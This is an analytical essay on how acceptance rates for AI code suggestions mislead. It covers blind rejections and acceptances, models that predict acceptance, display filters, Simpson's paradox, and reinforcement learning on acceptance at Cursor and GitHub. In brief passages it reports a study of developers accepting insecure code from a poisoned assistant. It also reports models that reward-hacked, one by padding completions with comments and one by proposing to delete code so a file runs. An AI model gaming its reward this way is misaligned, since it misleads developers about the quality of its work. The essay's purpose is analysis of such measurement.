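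The test scores were also a crude measure. Twenty-two students passed all 26 tests, and the average across all 55 students was 10.4. The 22 perfect scores account for that average, so the other 33 students passed at most two tests between them. The scores effectively showed only whether a program worked, and a nearly finished program that didn't compile scored the same as an empty file.

### When professionals take wrong code

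Experienced programmers also miss planted errors. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 30 professional developers worked on three tasks in which a careless solution would leave a security hole. Ten used a completion tool that offered insecure code, ten used a tool that generated insecure code from a written request, and ten had no AI tool. Depending on the flaw, three or four of the ten developers with the completion tool ended up with its insecure code, compared with seven to nine of the ten with the generation tool.

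One developer in the completion group had already chosen a secure encryption setting when he hit an unrelated error. While fixing the error, he accepted the tool's insecure setting without question. He later accepted an insecure key too, explaining that he "wasn't up for figuring out the key length".

But people can also accept bad code because they don't recognize the flaw. In the database task, nine of the ten developers with no AI tool wrote the same kind of security hole. If a tool had suggested that code, many could have read every character and still accepted it. Clover's "count--" is a better test of attention because nearly any student in a second programming course knows what it does.

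The completion group's lower figure also needs careful interpretation. Some members pasted in whole snippets from the web, which never triggered a suggestion, so they had nothing to reject. Others were retyping code they had found. They already knew what they were going to type, so they rejected the suggestions, including the insecure code, without evaluating them.

### Fast refusals by people who know what they want

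A quick rejection can also be a sound judgement. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Shraddha Barke and colleagues watched programmers work with Copilot and found that those with a clear plan scanned each suggestion for a function name or control structure they expected, such as a loop, and dismissed the suggestion if it wasn't there. One programmer who wanted a recursive solution, in which a function calls itself, immediately rejected code that used a loop. Another said "Oh God, no" and rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

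Four seconds is too short to check 16 lines, but it was long enough for these programmers to see that the code didn't match their plan. They rejected it deliberately for that reason, even though the loop may well have worked.

Experience probably makes such judgements faster. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) cites research in which expert programmers fixated on code more briefly than novices, reread less and skipped more. Hutchison and colleagues raise the same possibility for Clover, using Marvin Minsky's term "negative expertise", roughly knowing what won't work. A novice may look at the same line for ten seconds without understanding it.

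Brain recordings give a rough lower limit on how long a judgement takes. In *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, Kuo and Prat (2024) had programmers read lines of Python one item at a time. Responses to an item with an implausible meaning appeared 300 to 500 milliseconds after it came on screen, and responses to invalid syntax appeared after 500 to 800 milliseconds. The syntax response was stronger in more skilled programmers. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* reports a response to confusing code 400 to 700 milliseconds after programmers first looked at it.

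A programmer still has to decide and move a finger after that, so even an expert is unlikely to make a considered refusal within the 0.3 seconds that Al Awad and colleagues used as their threshold, but she could make one within about one second. Longer cutoffs, such as Meta's 750 milliseconds, may therefore discard some quick refusals by the people best able to judge the code.

### Blind acceptance

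Blind acceptance, the counterpart of blind rejection, means accepting a suggestion without ever reading it. Deferral is different as long as the user eventually checks the suggestion. In Mozannar's study, programmers didn't immediately check about 47% of the suggestions they deferred, or about 28 of 348 acceptances. They may have returned to some of those later. The number of blind acceptances could still be higher, since people may have labelled a glance as verification.

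Other studies suggest that the habit is common among students. In a Saarland University experiment described in The Decoder's *Programmers using AI ask fewer questions and may learn less deeply*, 19 students programmed either with each other or with an AI assistant. According to Sven Apel, who led the research, many of those with an assistant accepted its suggestions because they assumed the code was correct. Expertise seems to help. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed AI output critically, while novices more often reviewed it only superficially. People can also come to approve a coding agent's actions out of habit.

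The usual corrections to the acceptance rate deal only with rejections. Sourcegraph's 750-millisecond rule, for example, keeps every quick acceptance, although a programmer who presses Tab after a fifth of a second has had no more time to read the suggestion than one who presses Escape just as quickly. In the first section's invented log, 200 of the rejections and 50 of the acceptances might have been blind, made before the programmer could read the suggestion.

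| Suggestions removed | Accepted | Counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 700 | 20% |
| 200 blind rejections | 140 | 500 | 28% |
| 200 blind rejections and 50 blind acceptances | 90 | 450 | 20% |

Users accepted 20% of the suggestions they judged, not 28%. The full correction returns the rate to its original value here only because users also accepted 20% of the suggestions they didn't read. But a correction that leaves in any blind acceptances will give too high a figure.

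Blind acceptances are harder to find than blind rejections, because a developer who presses Tab quickly may plan to check the code later. An analyst would need to know what she did afterwards. The webcam tool from Albarazi and colleagues records which code a developer has viewed, so it might show whether she ever looked at what she accepted.

Planted errors offer another way to estimate how many suggestions users accept without reading. Suppose that people who read a suggestion always catch a planted error, and that people who don't read accept planted and real suggestions equally often. If users then accept 7% of planted errors, they also accept about 7% of the 700 real suggestions without reading them, or 49 of the 140 acceptances. The estimate will be too high if careful readers miss some of the errors, so the errors must be ones that any user would recognise. A company would also need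 volunteers and practice tasks, because it can't reasonably plant mistakes in its customers' software.

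## How much of acceptance is settled before the suggestion appears

A blind rejection or blind acceptance does not depend on the suggested code. Logs rarely show which decisions were blind, but a company can test how well it can predict acceptance without using the suggestion. The better the prediction, the more acceptance depends on the user, the task and the moment. Several teams have built models that make such predictions, mostly to avoid generating or showing suggestions that users would ignore.

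### A model in two stages

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, analysed two weeks of telemetry from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft who programmed in Python. Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions and they accepted 33,523, or 19.9%. (The paper gives 21.4%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The team began with the time a suggestion costs. A programmer has to check it, and she gains only if she accepts it and then spends less time editing it than she would have spent writing the code. If a rejected suggestion does her no good at all, a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is higher than

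(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

If a programmer doesn't have to wait for a suggestion and takes 5 seconds to check it, 15 to edit it and 40 to write the code herself, the threshold for the chance of acceptance is 5 ÷ (40 − 15), or 20%. In practice the team couldn't predict these times (its best model explained 13% of the variation in checking time), so it used fixed cutoffs.

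The system estimates that chance in up to two stages:

1. When the programmer pauses, a first model makes an estimate from the code in the file and her recent actions. No suggestion exists yet.
2. If the estimate is far enough from 50%, the system acts on it. After 30 rejections in a row, for instance, it can skip the request and save the cost of generating a suggestion.
3. Otherwise Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model makes a new estimate that also uses the suggestion's text, its length and Copilot's confidence in it.

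Models that predict acceptance are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the suggestion | 0.631 |
| Only the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it | 0.71 |
| Context and suggestion, tested on new programmers | 0.780 |
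| Context, suggestion and the programmer's identity | 0.795 |

In these logs, two facts about the suggestion predicted acceptance better than everything known before it was generated, which is evidence against the idea that users mostly decide in advance. But Copilot's confidence also depends on the code above the suggestion, which makes some lines easy to predict, so the 0.71 doesn't measure the suggestion's quality alone.

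Even the full model left most of the outcome unexplained. It correctly predicted the outcome for 81.1% of suggestions shown to new programmers, compared with 78.9% for predicting rejection every time.

Some of the model's confident predictions show how closely a suggestion's content is tied to its timing. When the team applied the model to the 21 recorded sessions from *Reading between the lines*, one group of completions that it predicted would likely be rejected began in the middle of a word, such as "agonal()" for a programmer who wanted "diagonal()" but was already typing it.

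In the same sessions, a programmer's state of mind seemed to matter a great deal. A model that didn't use participants' own labels for their activity predicted 61.9% of their decisions correctly, no better than always predicting a rejection. With the labels, accuracy rose to 83.6%. That figure overstates how well anyone could predict decisions in advance, because participants chose the labels afterwards, when they knew what they had done.

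### What hiding suggestions does to the rate

Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter on stored logs in which users had accepted 22.5% of suggestions, so 77.5% of suggestions hidden at random would have been ones users rejected. The filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would also not have had to generate 12.9% of all suggestions. If the system always generated the suggestion before deciding whether to hide it, it could hide 52.9% of suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those.

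| Per 1,000 suggestions | Show all | Hide 25.3% | Hide 52.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Wrongly hidden | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The paper gives 45.6% for the last column, but its formula subtracts too little because it treats the wrongly hidden suggestions as 4.6% of accepted suggestions rather than 4.6% of all suggestions. Even the corrected figure is a large rise, though the model writes the same code and users would accept a fifth fewer suggestions. They might still be better off with 529 fewer interruptions, but stored logs can't show whether they would be. GitHub has since put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

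### Prediction from editor behaviour

Al Awad and colleagues went further in their companion paper, with a filter that used neither the suggestion nor the text of the code. It used typing speed, pauses, undo commands, open files, error counts and recent acceptances. They say the filter never inspects code, though one input is a complexity score that the plugin calculates by parsing the file.

As in the timing trial, nine people used the plugin regularly. The filter's AUC was 0.726 on 464 suggestions held back for testing. This is higher than the 0.631 from Microsoft's first stage, but the test was easier. The team divided individual suggestions at random, so the filter had trained on other suggestions from the same people, and probably from the same sessions. Mozannar's team put all the suggestions from a session in either the training set or the test set.

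The team set the cutoff low, blocking a request only if the estimated chance of acceptance was 10% or less. In the test, this cutoff would have filtered out 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. The team then turned the filter on in the plugin.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Blocked | 0 | 768 |
| Shown | 2,319 | 1,422 |
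| Accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Acceptance rate | 18.4% | 34.2% |

Removing unwanted suggestions can't account for the whole rise in the acceptance rate. At the earlier rate, developers would have accepted about 403 suggestions if the plugin had answered all 2,190 requests. A perfect filter would have kept all 403 among the 1,422 suggestions it showed, for a rate of about 28.4%. At least 5.8 points of the 15.8-point rise therefore came from something else.

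The filter may have caused the rise by interrupting developers less often, which made them more willing to read the remaining suggestions. As in the timing trial, growing familiarity with the plugin or a change in tasks could also explain the rise. Chance is a less likely explanation, because z is still about 3.3 after the same correction for clustering, down from 10.9.

The filter can also change whose decisions the acceptance rate reflects. It relies heavily on whether a user accepted recent suggestions, so someone who rejects several in a row may get fewer, and a growing share may go to people who accept them.

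### Six months of industrial logs

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,239 log entries from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. They calculated 54 features for each suggestion, of which 20 described the developer's previous seven days, 17 the project's previous seven days, and 17 the suggestion and its immediate setting.

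A feature counted as separating accepted from rejected suggestions if the difference was statistically significant and Cliff's delta was above 0.147 in either direction. Cliff's delta compares every accepted suggestion with every rejected one. A value of 0.147 means, ignoring ties, that the accepted suggestion has the higher value in about 57% of pairs. By this test, accepted suggestions tended to go to:

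- developers and projects with higher recent acceptance rates and more recent acceptances
- developers with longer average gaps between triggers
- developers whose recent suggestions had been longer and slower to arrive
- projects with less code above the cursor
- older versions of the editor

Only one of the 17 immediate features, the editor version, passed. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above, the time it took to generate and the time of day all failed. The time-of-day result fits GitHub's 2022 finding that the hour hardly mattered once habits were taken into account.

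Jiang and colleagues found that developers who trigger suggestions less often accept a larger share of them. The team suggests that longer gaps between triggers mean fewer interruptions, so developers can consider each suggestion properly. But the study measured each developer's average gap over a week, not the pause before each suggestion. Developers with longer gaps may instead type more slowly or do a different kind of work. To find out whether a longer pause helps, the team would need to compare short and long pauses by the same developer, which the timestamps in the logs should allow.

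The paper's advice to put quality before speed has the same weakness. The advice rests on the finding that accepted suggestions were longer and slower to appear, which is taken to mean that developers will wait for longer, better ones. But those lengths and delays were also weekly averages, and neither the length nor the delay of the individual suggestion made a significant difference to whether it was accepted.

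The team then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features, none of which describes the suggestion being predicted. When tested on the last fifth of the logs, the network predicted correctly 97.3% of the time. Always predicting a rejection would have been correct about 90% of the time, because developers accepted about one suggestion in ten. The network identified 86% of the acceptances, and 86% of the acceptances it predicted were correct.

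Taken at face value, these figures mean that acceptance at this company was almost entirely settled before the suggestion appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft result. Without the editor version as an input, accuracy falls to 89.9%, about the same as always predicting a rejection. The company says that newer editor versions tend to come with newer models, so the version may partly indicate which model was used. It could also reflect changes in logging. If some versions logged acceptances as rejections, as Amazon's toolkit did, the version would predict the log entry much better than the user's decision. The paper also doesn't state whether the seven-day averages exclude the suggestion being predicted. If they include it, the network's input contained part of the answer.

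### Predictable does not mean unrelated to the model

Recent acceptance was among the strongest predictors in both of these studies. A developer's recent acceptance rate reflects the quality of earlier suggestions as well as her habits, since she may accept many suggestions in a row because the assistant is good at the task she is working on. Suggestion quality may therefore still matter even when a model can predict acceptance from this rate.

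*Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2024) separates the influences somewhat better. It examined a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 Google developers. Its regression gives each developer a separate baseline, so habitual accepters distort the other estimates less. It reports odds ratios, which multiply the odds of acceptance when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a hypothetical starting acceptance rate of 25%.

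| Change | Odds ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds Google's style certification for the language | 1.31 | 30.3% |
| The model's quality score is one standard deviation higher | 1.23 | 29.1% |
| Developer hasn't used the language in 90 days (compared with 10–25% of her code) | 0.91 | 23.3% |
| The file contains tests | 0.79 | 20.9% |
| The suggestion is in the shortest third (compared with the middle third) | 0.78 | 20.7% |

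The developer's certification mattered more than a fairly large improvement in the quality score, and being in a test file mattered about as much. One developer reported being unable to judge suggestions in C++ and so having very little trust in them. In the Copilot data from Dohmke and colleagues, the most active developers accepted the smallest share of suggestions. That seems to conflict with these findings, but the two studies measured different kinds of experience, since a programmer can be very active on GitHub and new to C++.

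### Changes in who uses the tool

A factor can predict individual decisions poorly and still change the average a lot. The 21 programmers in *Reading between the lines* used the same version of Copilot, but their acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. With about 49 suggestions each, chance alone would give their rates a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was about 12. By a rough calculation from these numbers, differences between people and their tasks account for only 4% of the variation in individual decisions. Yet a company whose users resembled the person at 60.7% would report about four times the acceptance rate of one whose users resembled the person at 14.3%.

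The mix of users also changes as people stop using the assistant. Suppose 50 users accept 40 of every 100 suggestions and another 50 accept 20, for an overall rate of 30%. If half of the second group leave, the rate rises to 33.3%, even though the remaining users accept suggestions as often as before. This could explain part of the rise over several months that Dohmke and colleagues interpret as learning, since each month's rate covers only people who still received suggestions.

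Engineers who keep using a coding tool differ from those who stop. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's introduction of command-line coding agents in early 2026. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on at least 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying its command-line version than engineers who hadn't used Copilot in their editor, but lower odds of continuing to use the command-line version. Engineers who created at least two pull requests a week were more likely to try the tool and to keep using it.

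Programming languages have a similar effect. In *Beyond Acceptance Rates*, Schrijver studied data from 26,000 users of JetBrains editors and found no real correlation between acceptance rates in each language and models' benchmark scores in that language. The available benchmarks were limited, but the result suggests that a high acceptance rate in Python doesn't necessarily mean the model is best at Python.

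### A better assistant with a lower rate

In this invented example, assistant B has the higher acceptance rate in both languages. (A's two rates are the ones that JetBrains reported for Python and for C and C++.)

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 304 of 800 (38%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| C++ | 36 of 200 (18%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Total | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

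B's acceptance rate is two points higher than A's in each language but eight points lower overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 80% of A's suggestions are in Python, where users of both assistants accept a larger share, while 70% of B's are in C++. With A's mix of languages, B's overall rate would be 36%, ten points higher than its actual rate.

A company that compared only the overall acceptance rates would keep the worse assistant, assuming that acceptance measures what the company wants. Overall rates can also mislead about a single product over time. If a company improves its model just as a large C++ team starts using it, the overall acceptance rate may fall.

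### Remedies and their limits

To randomise by user, the company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B and keeps her on it. With enough users, both groups will contain similar shares of C++ programmers, novices and sceptics, and will also be similar in ways nobody measured. Randomising each request requires fewer users because each one tries both versions, but a run of poor suggestions from A may lead a user to ignore a good one from B.

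The main limit is the number of users. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result) takes about 8,200 independent suggestions per group. If each user sees 100 suggestions and the within-user correlation is 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, the company needs about 490 users per group. Measures of output can be even noisier. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and estimated a productivity gain of 26%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

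Random assignment also doesn't make the suggestions comparable. If B includes a filter like Microsoft's, its users see suggestions only when they are likely to accept them, so B's rate will be higher even if the suggested code is identical. Reporting accepted suggestions per assigned user alongside the rate would show the difference.

Without an experiment, an analyst can compare suggestions within the same user and language, such as one person's Python suggestions before and after a change of assistant. This removes stable differences between people, but not the effects of practice or a new project. Finer comparisons leave fewer suggestions in each group. The analyst also has to avoid adjusting for anything the assistant affects. If the new assistant's suggestions are better, its users will soon have higher recent acceptance rates, so comparing only users with equal recent rates would hide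 much of its advantage.

A company can calculate each assistant's rate for every language and combine the rates using the same fixed weights. With half the weight on each language, A scores 28% and B scores 30%. B wins with any weights because it leads in both languages. If B's rate in C++ were 15%, the result would depend on the weights: B would score 35% to A's 34% with A's language mix, but 22.5% to A's 24% with its own. The company should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results, preferably to match the work its users do. Weighting by language doesn't correct for differences in users, tasks or timing.

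An assistant's acceptance rate can rise because users who accept fewer suggestions turn it off. Suppose a company assigns 100 users to each of two versions, A and B. In each group, half the users accept 40% of suggestions and half accept 20%. Everyone keeps A, but 25 of the less willing users turn B off. If each remaining user sees 100 suggestions, B's acceptance rate is 33.3% and A's is 30%, but B has 25 acceptances per person assigned and A has 30. To count everyone assigned, the company needs a record of who was in each group that doesn't depend on the assistant's telemetry, which may stop when a user turns the assistant off. It also needs to ask people why they left, because someone who changed editors and someone who couldn't stand the interruptions both count as zero acceptances.

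## Training models on acceptance: Cursor Tab and GitHub Copilot

A company that can predict which suggestions users will probably reject can withhold them or train its model to stop producing them. Copilot was already filtering out such suggestions in 2022. In 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described training its model on users' live decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Companies use both methods to raise the acceptance rate, which makes a rise harder to interpret.

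### Copilot's 15% filter

Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension for *copilot internals* (2022). Before contacting the model, the extension calculated a "contextual filter score" from 11 features, including the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. Because no suggestion existed yet, the score depended only on the context. If it was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion.

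Some features had a large effect. An opening parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of 0.932, and a closing one −0.999. Thakkar describes the filter as a logistic regression, so that gap multiplies the odds by about seven. Changing a closing parenthesis to an opening one, with everything else unchanged, would raise a score of 15% to about 55%.

GitHub later made the filter more sophisticated. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) credits the new version with a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate. If the new filter also removed 5.7% of the suggestions shown, users would have accepted no more suggestions than before.

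### A reward with a threshold built in

Cursor's assistant, Tab, predicts the user's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. In September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, considered a separate filter like Copilot's but chose to change the model itself, which already had a detailed representation of the code. They used reinforcement learning, which gives each action a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase the average reward.

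They illustrate the method with three rewards:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case.

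The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection:

(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*

Rewards of 0.85 for an acceptance and −0.15 for a rejection would set the threshold at 15%. Only the ratio matters, so 3 and −1 would set the same 25% threshold as 0.75 and −0.25. A company that chooses 25% is deciding that one acceptance makes up for three rejections. It could base that decision on time, as in the earlier example from Microsoft's work on display filters, where the threshold came to 20%.

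Jackson and colleagues say the resulting model "targets a particular accept rate", but 25% is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, so the overall rate will normally be higher. Suppose the model could show a suggestion at 300 moments, with a 60% chance of acceptance at 100 of them, 30% at another 100, and 10% at the rest. The total reward is the number of accepted suggestions minus 0.25 times the number shown.

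| Moments when the model shows a suggestion | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | 100 | 60 | 60% | 35 |
| 60% and 30% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 40 |
| All | 300 | 100 | 33% | 25 |

The reward is highest when the acceptance rate is 45%. A company that picked the model with the highest acceptance rate would choose the 60% version and lose a third of those 90 acceptances. Cursor's reward is a better target than the acceptance rate because it trains the model to show suggestions that are useful but uncertain.

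This simple version has a serious flaw: it gives the same reward for an accepted closing bracket as for an accepted ten-line function. A bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.65, while a function with a 35% chance has one of 0.10, even though the function would save far more typing. The model could also increase its reward by splitting one suggestion in two, as in the example from GitHub's 2022 study. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and showing more suggestions. The post doesn't give the formula, so outsiders can't check how well it corrects the bias towards short suggestions.

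### Learning from live users

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a method that lets the model vary its actions and then makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The basic formula is

gradient of the average reward = average of [*R* × gradient of log *π*(action | situation)]

*R* is the reward, and *π* is the probability that the model gives to an action in a situation. Training makes an accepted suggestion more likely in similar situations and a rejected one less likely, but a rejection has only a third as much weight. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so in this basic form it has no direct effect on the model.

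The formula works only if the actions come from the current version of the model. After each update, the existing logs come from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect new data from it. In 2025 each round took one and a half to two hours. Most companies instead train on stored data or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

Live training can also leave some mistakes uncorrected. If the model wrongly stops showing suggestions in some situation, users can't accept any there, so the log contains no data to correct it. Detecting that users now want help would require occasionally showing suggestions there at random.

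### Rejections of suggestions nobody read

Blind rejections distort this reward. Suppose users accept a certain suggestion 30% of the time when they read it. With a 25% threshold, its expected reward is 0.05, so the model should show it. But if users reject it without reading it one time in five, the logged acceptance rate is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. The expected reward falls to −0.01, so training discourages the model from showing the suggestion, even though its acceptance rate among users who read it is above the threshold.

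More generally, if users read a share *r* of the suggestions, they have to accept more than *t* ÷ *r* of those they read for the expected reward to be positive.

| Share of suggestions that users read | Acceptance needed among readers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 27.8% |
| 80% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 100% |

The ITMO University trial logged 8.3% of suggestions as blind rejections. That share would raise the requirement only to 27.3%, but the true share of unread suggestions was probably much higher.

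Suppressing a suggestion that users won't read can be the right decision. If all the unread suggestions appeared while users were typing fast, and the model could recognise those moments, it would learn to withhold the suggestion only then. Training does harm when the model can't recognise those moments and learns to avoid the suggested code instead. Jackson and colleagues describe the situation as the state of the user's codebase, which may not show how fast the user is typing.

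A company could give a reward of 0 when a user rejects a suggestion without reading it. The expected reward would then be *r*(*p* − *t*), where *p* is the acceptance rate among readers, so it would be positive whenever *p* is above the threshold *t*. But the company would need a reliable way to identify unread suggestions, and this removes the penalty for showing text to someone who is busy typing. A small penalty for unread suggestions might be a reasonable compromise.

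Blind acceptances cause the opposite error. If users accept 10% of displayed suggestions without reading them and 20% of the rest after reading them, the logged rate is 28%. The model would learn to show such suggestions even though users who read them accept them at a rate below the threshold. Cursor's post doesn't discuss either problem or mention a minimum display time.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

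Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two changes gives the number of accepted suggestions:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011

Users accepted about 1% more suggestions, or between 0.1% and 2.2% more once rounding is taken into account. That is hardly any change.

GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature launched in February 2025 that proposes changes to existing code as well as insertions at the cursor. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (GitHub, 2025) covers three releases, each compared in an A/B test with the model then in use. The accepted-suggestions column below is calculated by the same multiplication.

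| Release (2025) | Shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions | Hide rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1.1% | – |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% | −17.5% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% | −20.0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% | −25.6% |

GitHub's three releases rank in opposite orders by change in acceptance rate and by change in accepted suggestions. The November release raised the acceptance rate the most and was the only one after which users accepted fewer suggestions. If each release's effects lasted and compounded, the three together raised the acceptance rate by 71% but accepted suggestions by only 24%, and all of the increase in accepted suggestions came from the April release.

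These calculations assume that the published changes are relative (a rise of 10% takes a rate from 20% to 22%, not 30%) and that both versions had the same number of opportunities to show a suggestion. They also assume that the companies pooled all suggestions instead of averaging each user's rate. Neither company gives margins of error, so November's 4.5% fall may be due to chance. The result is also a count of suggestions, which could stay the same even if the amount of accepted code changed a great deal.

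### The case for fewer interruptions

Both companies argue that showing fewer suggestions is itself an improvement. Jackson and colleagues write that a low acceptance rate means too many wrong suggestions, which distract programmers. They add that in some situations even a perfect model couldn't know what the user will do next, so it should show nothing. GitHub made its May model show next edit suggestions less often because developers had complained of too many.

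The size of the gain depends on the starting acceptance rate, which neither company gives. The table assumes 25%.

| Per 1,000 suggestions shown before the release | Shown | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Cursor Tab, September | 790 | 253 | 537 |
| Copilot, April | 1,179 | 324 | 855 |
| Copilot, May | 812 | 250 | 562 |
| Copilot, November | 755 | 239 | 516 |

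On this assumption, Cursor's users accepted as many suggestions as before and saw 213 fewer unwanted ones. If checking each unwanted suggestion took five seconds, the new model would save them almost 18 minutes. The real saving is smaller because people ignore many suggestions without checking them.

GitHub's hide rate is better evidence that users found the suggestions less annoying, because hiding a suggestion takes a deliberate action and ignoring one doesn't. The hide rate was bound to fall somewhat as acceptance rose, since users don't hide suggestions they have accepted. But in November the hide rate fell by 26%, while the share of suggestions that users didn't accept fell by only 9% under the 25% assumption.

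April's figures are the most convincing, because Copilot showed more suggestions and users still hid a smaller share of them. If GitHub divides hidden suggestions by shown ones, the number hidden fell by about 3% while the number accepted rose by 30%. Withholding doubtful suggestions can't explain that result, but it could explain much of the improvement in May and November, although GitHub also reports higher-quality suggestions in both.

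The hide rate doesn't show whether the model has stopped making useful suggestions, because users can't hide or reject a suggestion that never appears. Whether April's or November's release was the greater improvement depends on how disruptive a rejected suggestion is. If both are scored from the same 25% starting point, as accepted suggestions minus *t* times shown suggestions, April's release scores higher when *t* is below about 20%, and November's scores higher when *t* is above that, including at Cursor's illustrative threshold of 25%. A developer who barely notices grey text would have good reason to prefer April's release.

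### Selecting models by acceptance

GitHub trains its model for next edit suggestions using grades from a large reasoning model as the reward, rather than user acceptance. The reasoning model grades each edit against written criteria, including whether the proposed change is easy to read on screen. GitHub's staff regularly examine the edits and revise the criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful ones.

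GitHub uses acceptance later in the process, when it chooses which model to ship. It trains dozens of candidates a month and runs A/B tests on the most promising ones, tracking how often users accept suggestions, how often suggestions are hidden, and how long they take to appear. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model over the summer of 2025. Repeatedly choosing the candidate whose suggestions users accept most often also optimises for acceptance, though less directly than Cursor's training does. It will favour a more cautious model over an equally capable one that shows more suggestions, unless GitHub also considers how much users accept in total.

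RLinf's open recipe, modelled on Cursor's, uses acceptance as the reward and puts the new model into production if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. This test can't catch a model that has learned to raise acceptance without helping users, because the higher rate would count as a success.

### From acceptance to retained characters

GitHub built the original Copilot to achieve the highest acceptance rate possible, but developers said the result didn't meet their needs. That experience led to its warning that a focus on acceptance can favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that users accept and keep.

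This measure can reverse the ranking of two models, as an invented example shows.

| | Short suggestions | Long suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 100 |
| Characters in each | 10 | 60 |
| Accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Share of accepted characters kept | 95% | 80% |
| Accepted and retained characters | 380 | 1,200 |

The model with short suggestions has a much higher acceptance rate, but the other leaves three times as much text in the file.

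GitHub's October 2025 completion model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If both figures are per suggestion shown, the text kept from each accepted suggestion grew by about 7%, so most of the gain came from more frequent acceptance. GitHub doesn't specify what it divides the characters by or how long they must survive. Measured retention also depends on how much editing is allowed. *copilot internals* found that the 2022 extension treated a suggestion as still present if less than half of its words had changed. GitHub's study of the same year allowed changes to less than a third of the characters.

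Rewarding length also causes problems. An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, "over-optimized for longer completions" and added too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers wanted, and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It doesn't say that retained characters were the reward in that version, but counting them wouldn't have exposed the problem, because programmers may well keep a harmless comment. An 80-character line with 160 characters of obvious comments would score three times as much as the line alone if the programmer kept both.

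Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had a similar experience with its Windsurf editor. *Windsurf Tab v2* warns that raising the acceptance rate by predicting less often could, in the extreme, produce a "Captain Obvious" model that appears once an hour. Cognition therefore tried to keep the frequency of predictions constant, and it reports 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate. Unlike Cursor's gain, this gives users more code for the same number of interruptions. Cognition also describes a typical training failure in which a user types "def" to begin a Python function and the model proposes deleting it, because the file would then run again.

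### Changes in 2026

For edits far from the cursor, GitHub tried a reward that doesn't depend on acceptance. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) reports an A/B test in which developers wrote 23% more code through edit suggestions when Copilot could also propose distant ones. But they rejected the distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. GitHub then trained the part of the system that chooses a location, rewarding it when its prediction was close to where the developer's cursor eventually went. The amount of code written through edit suggestions rose again, and the rejection rate fell.

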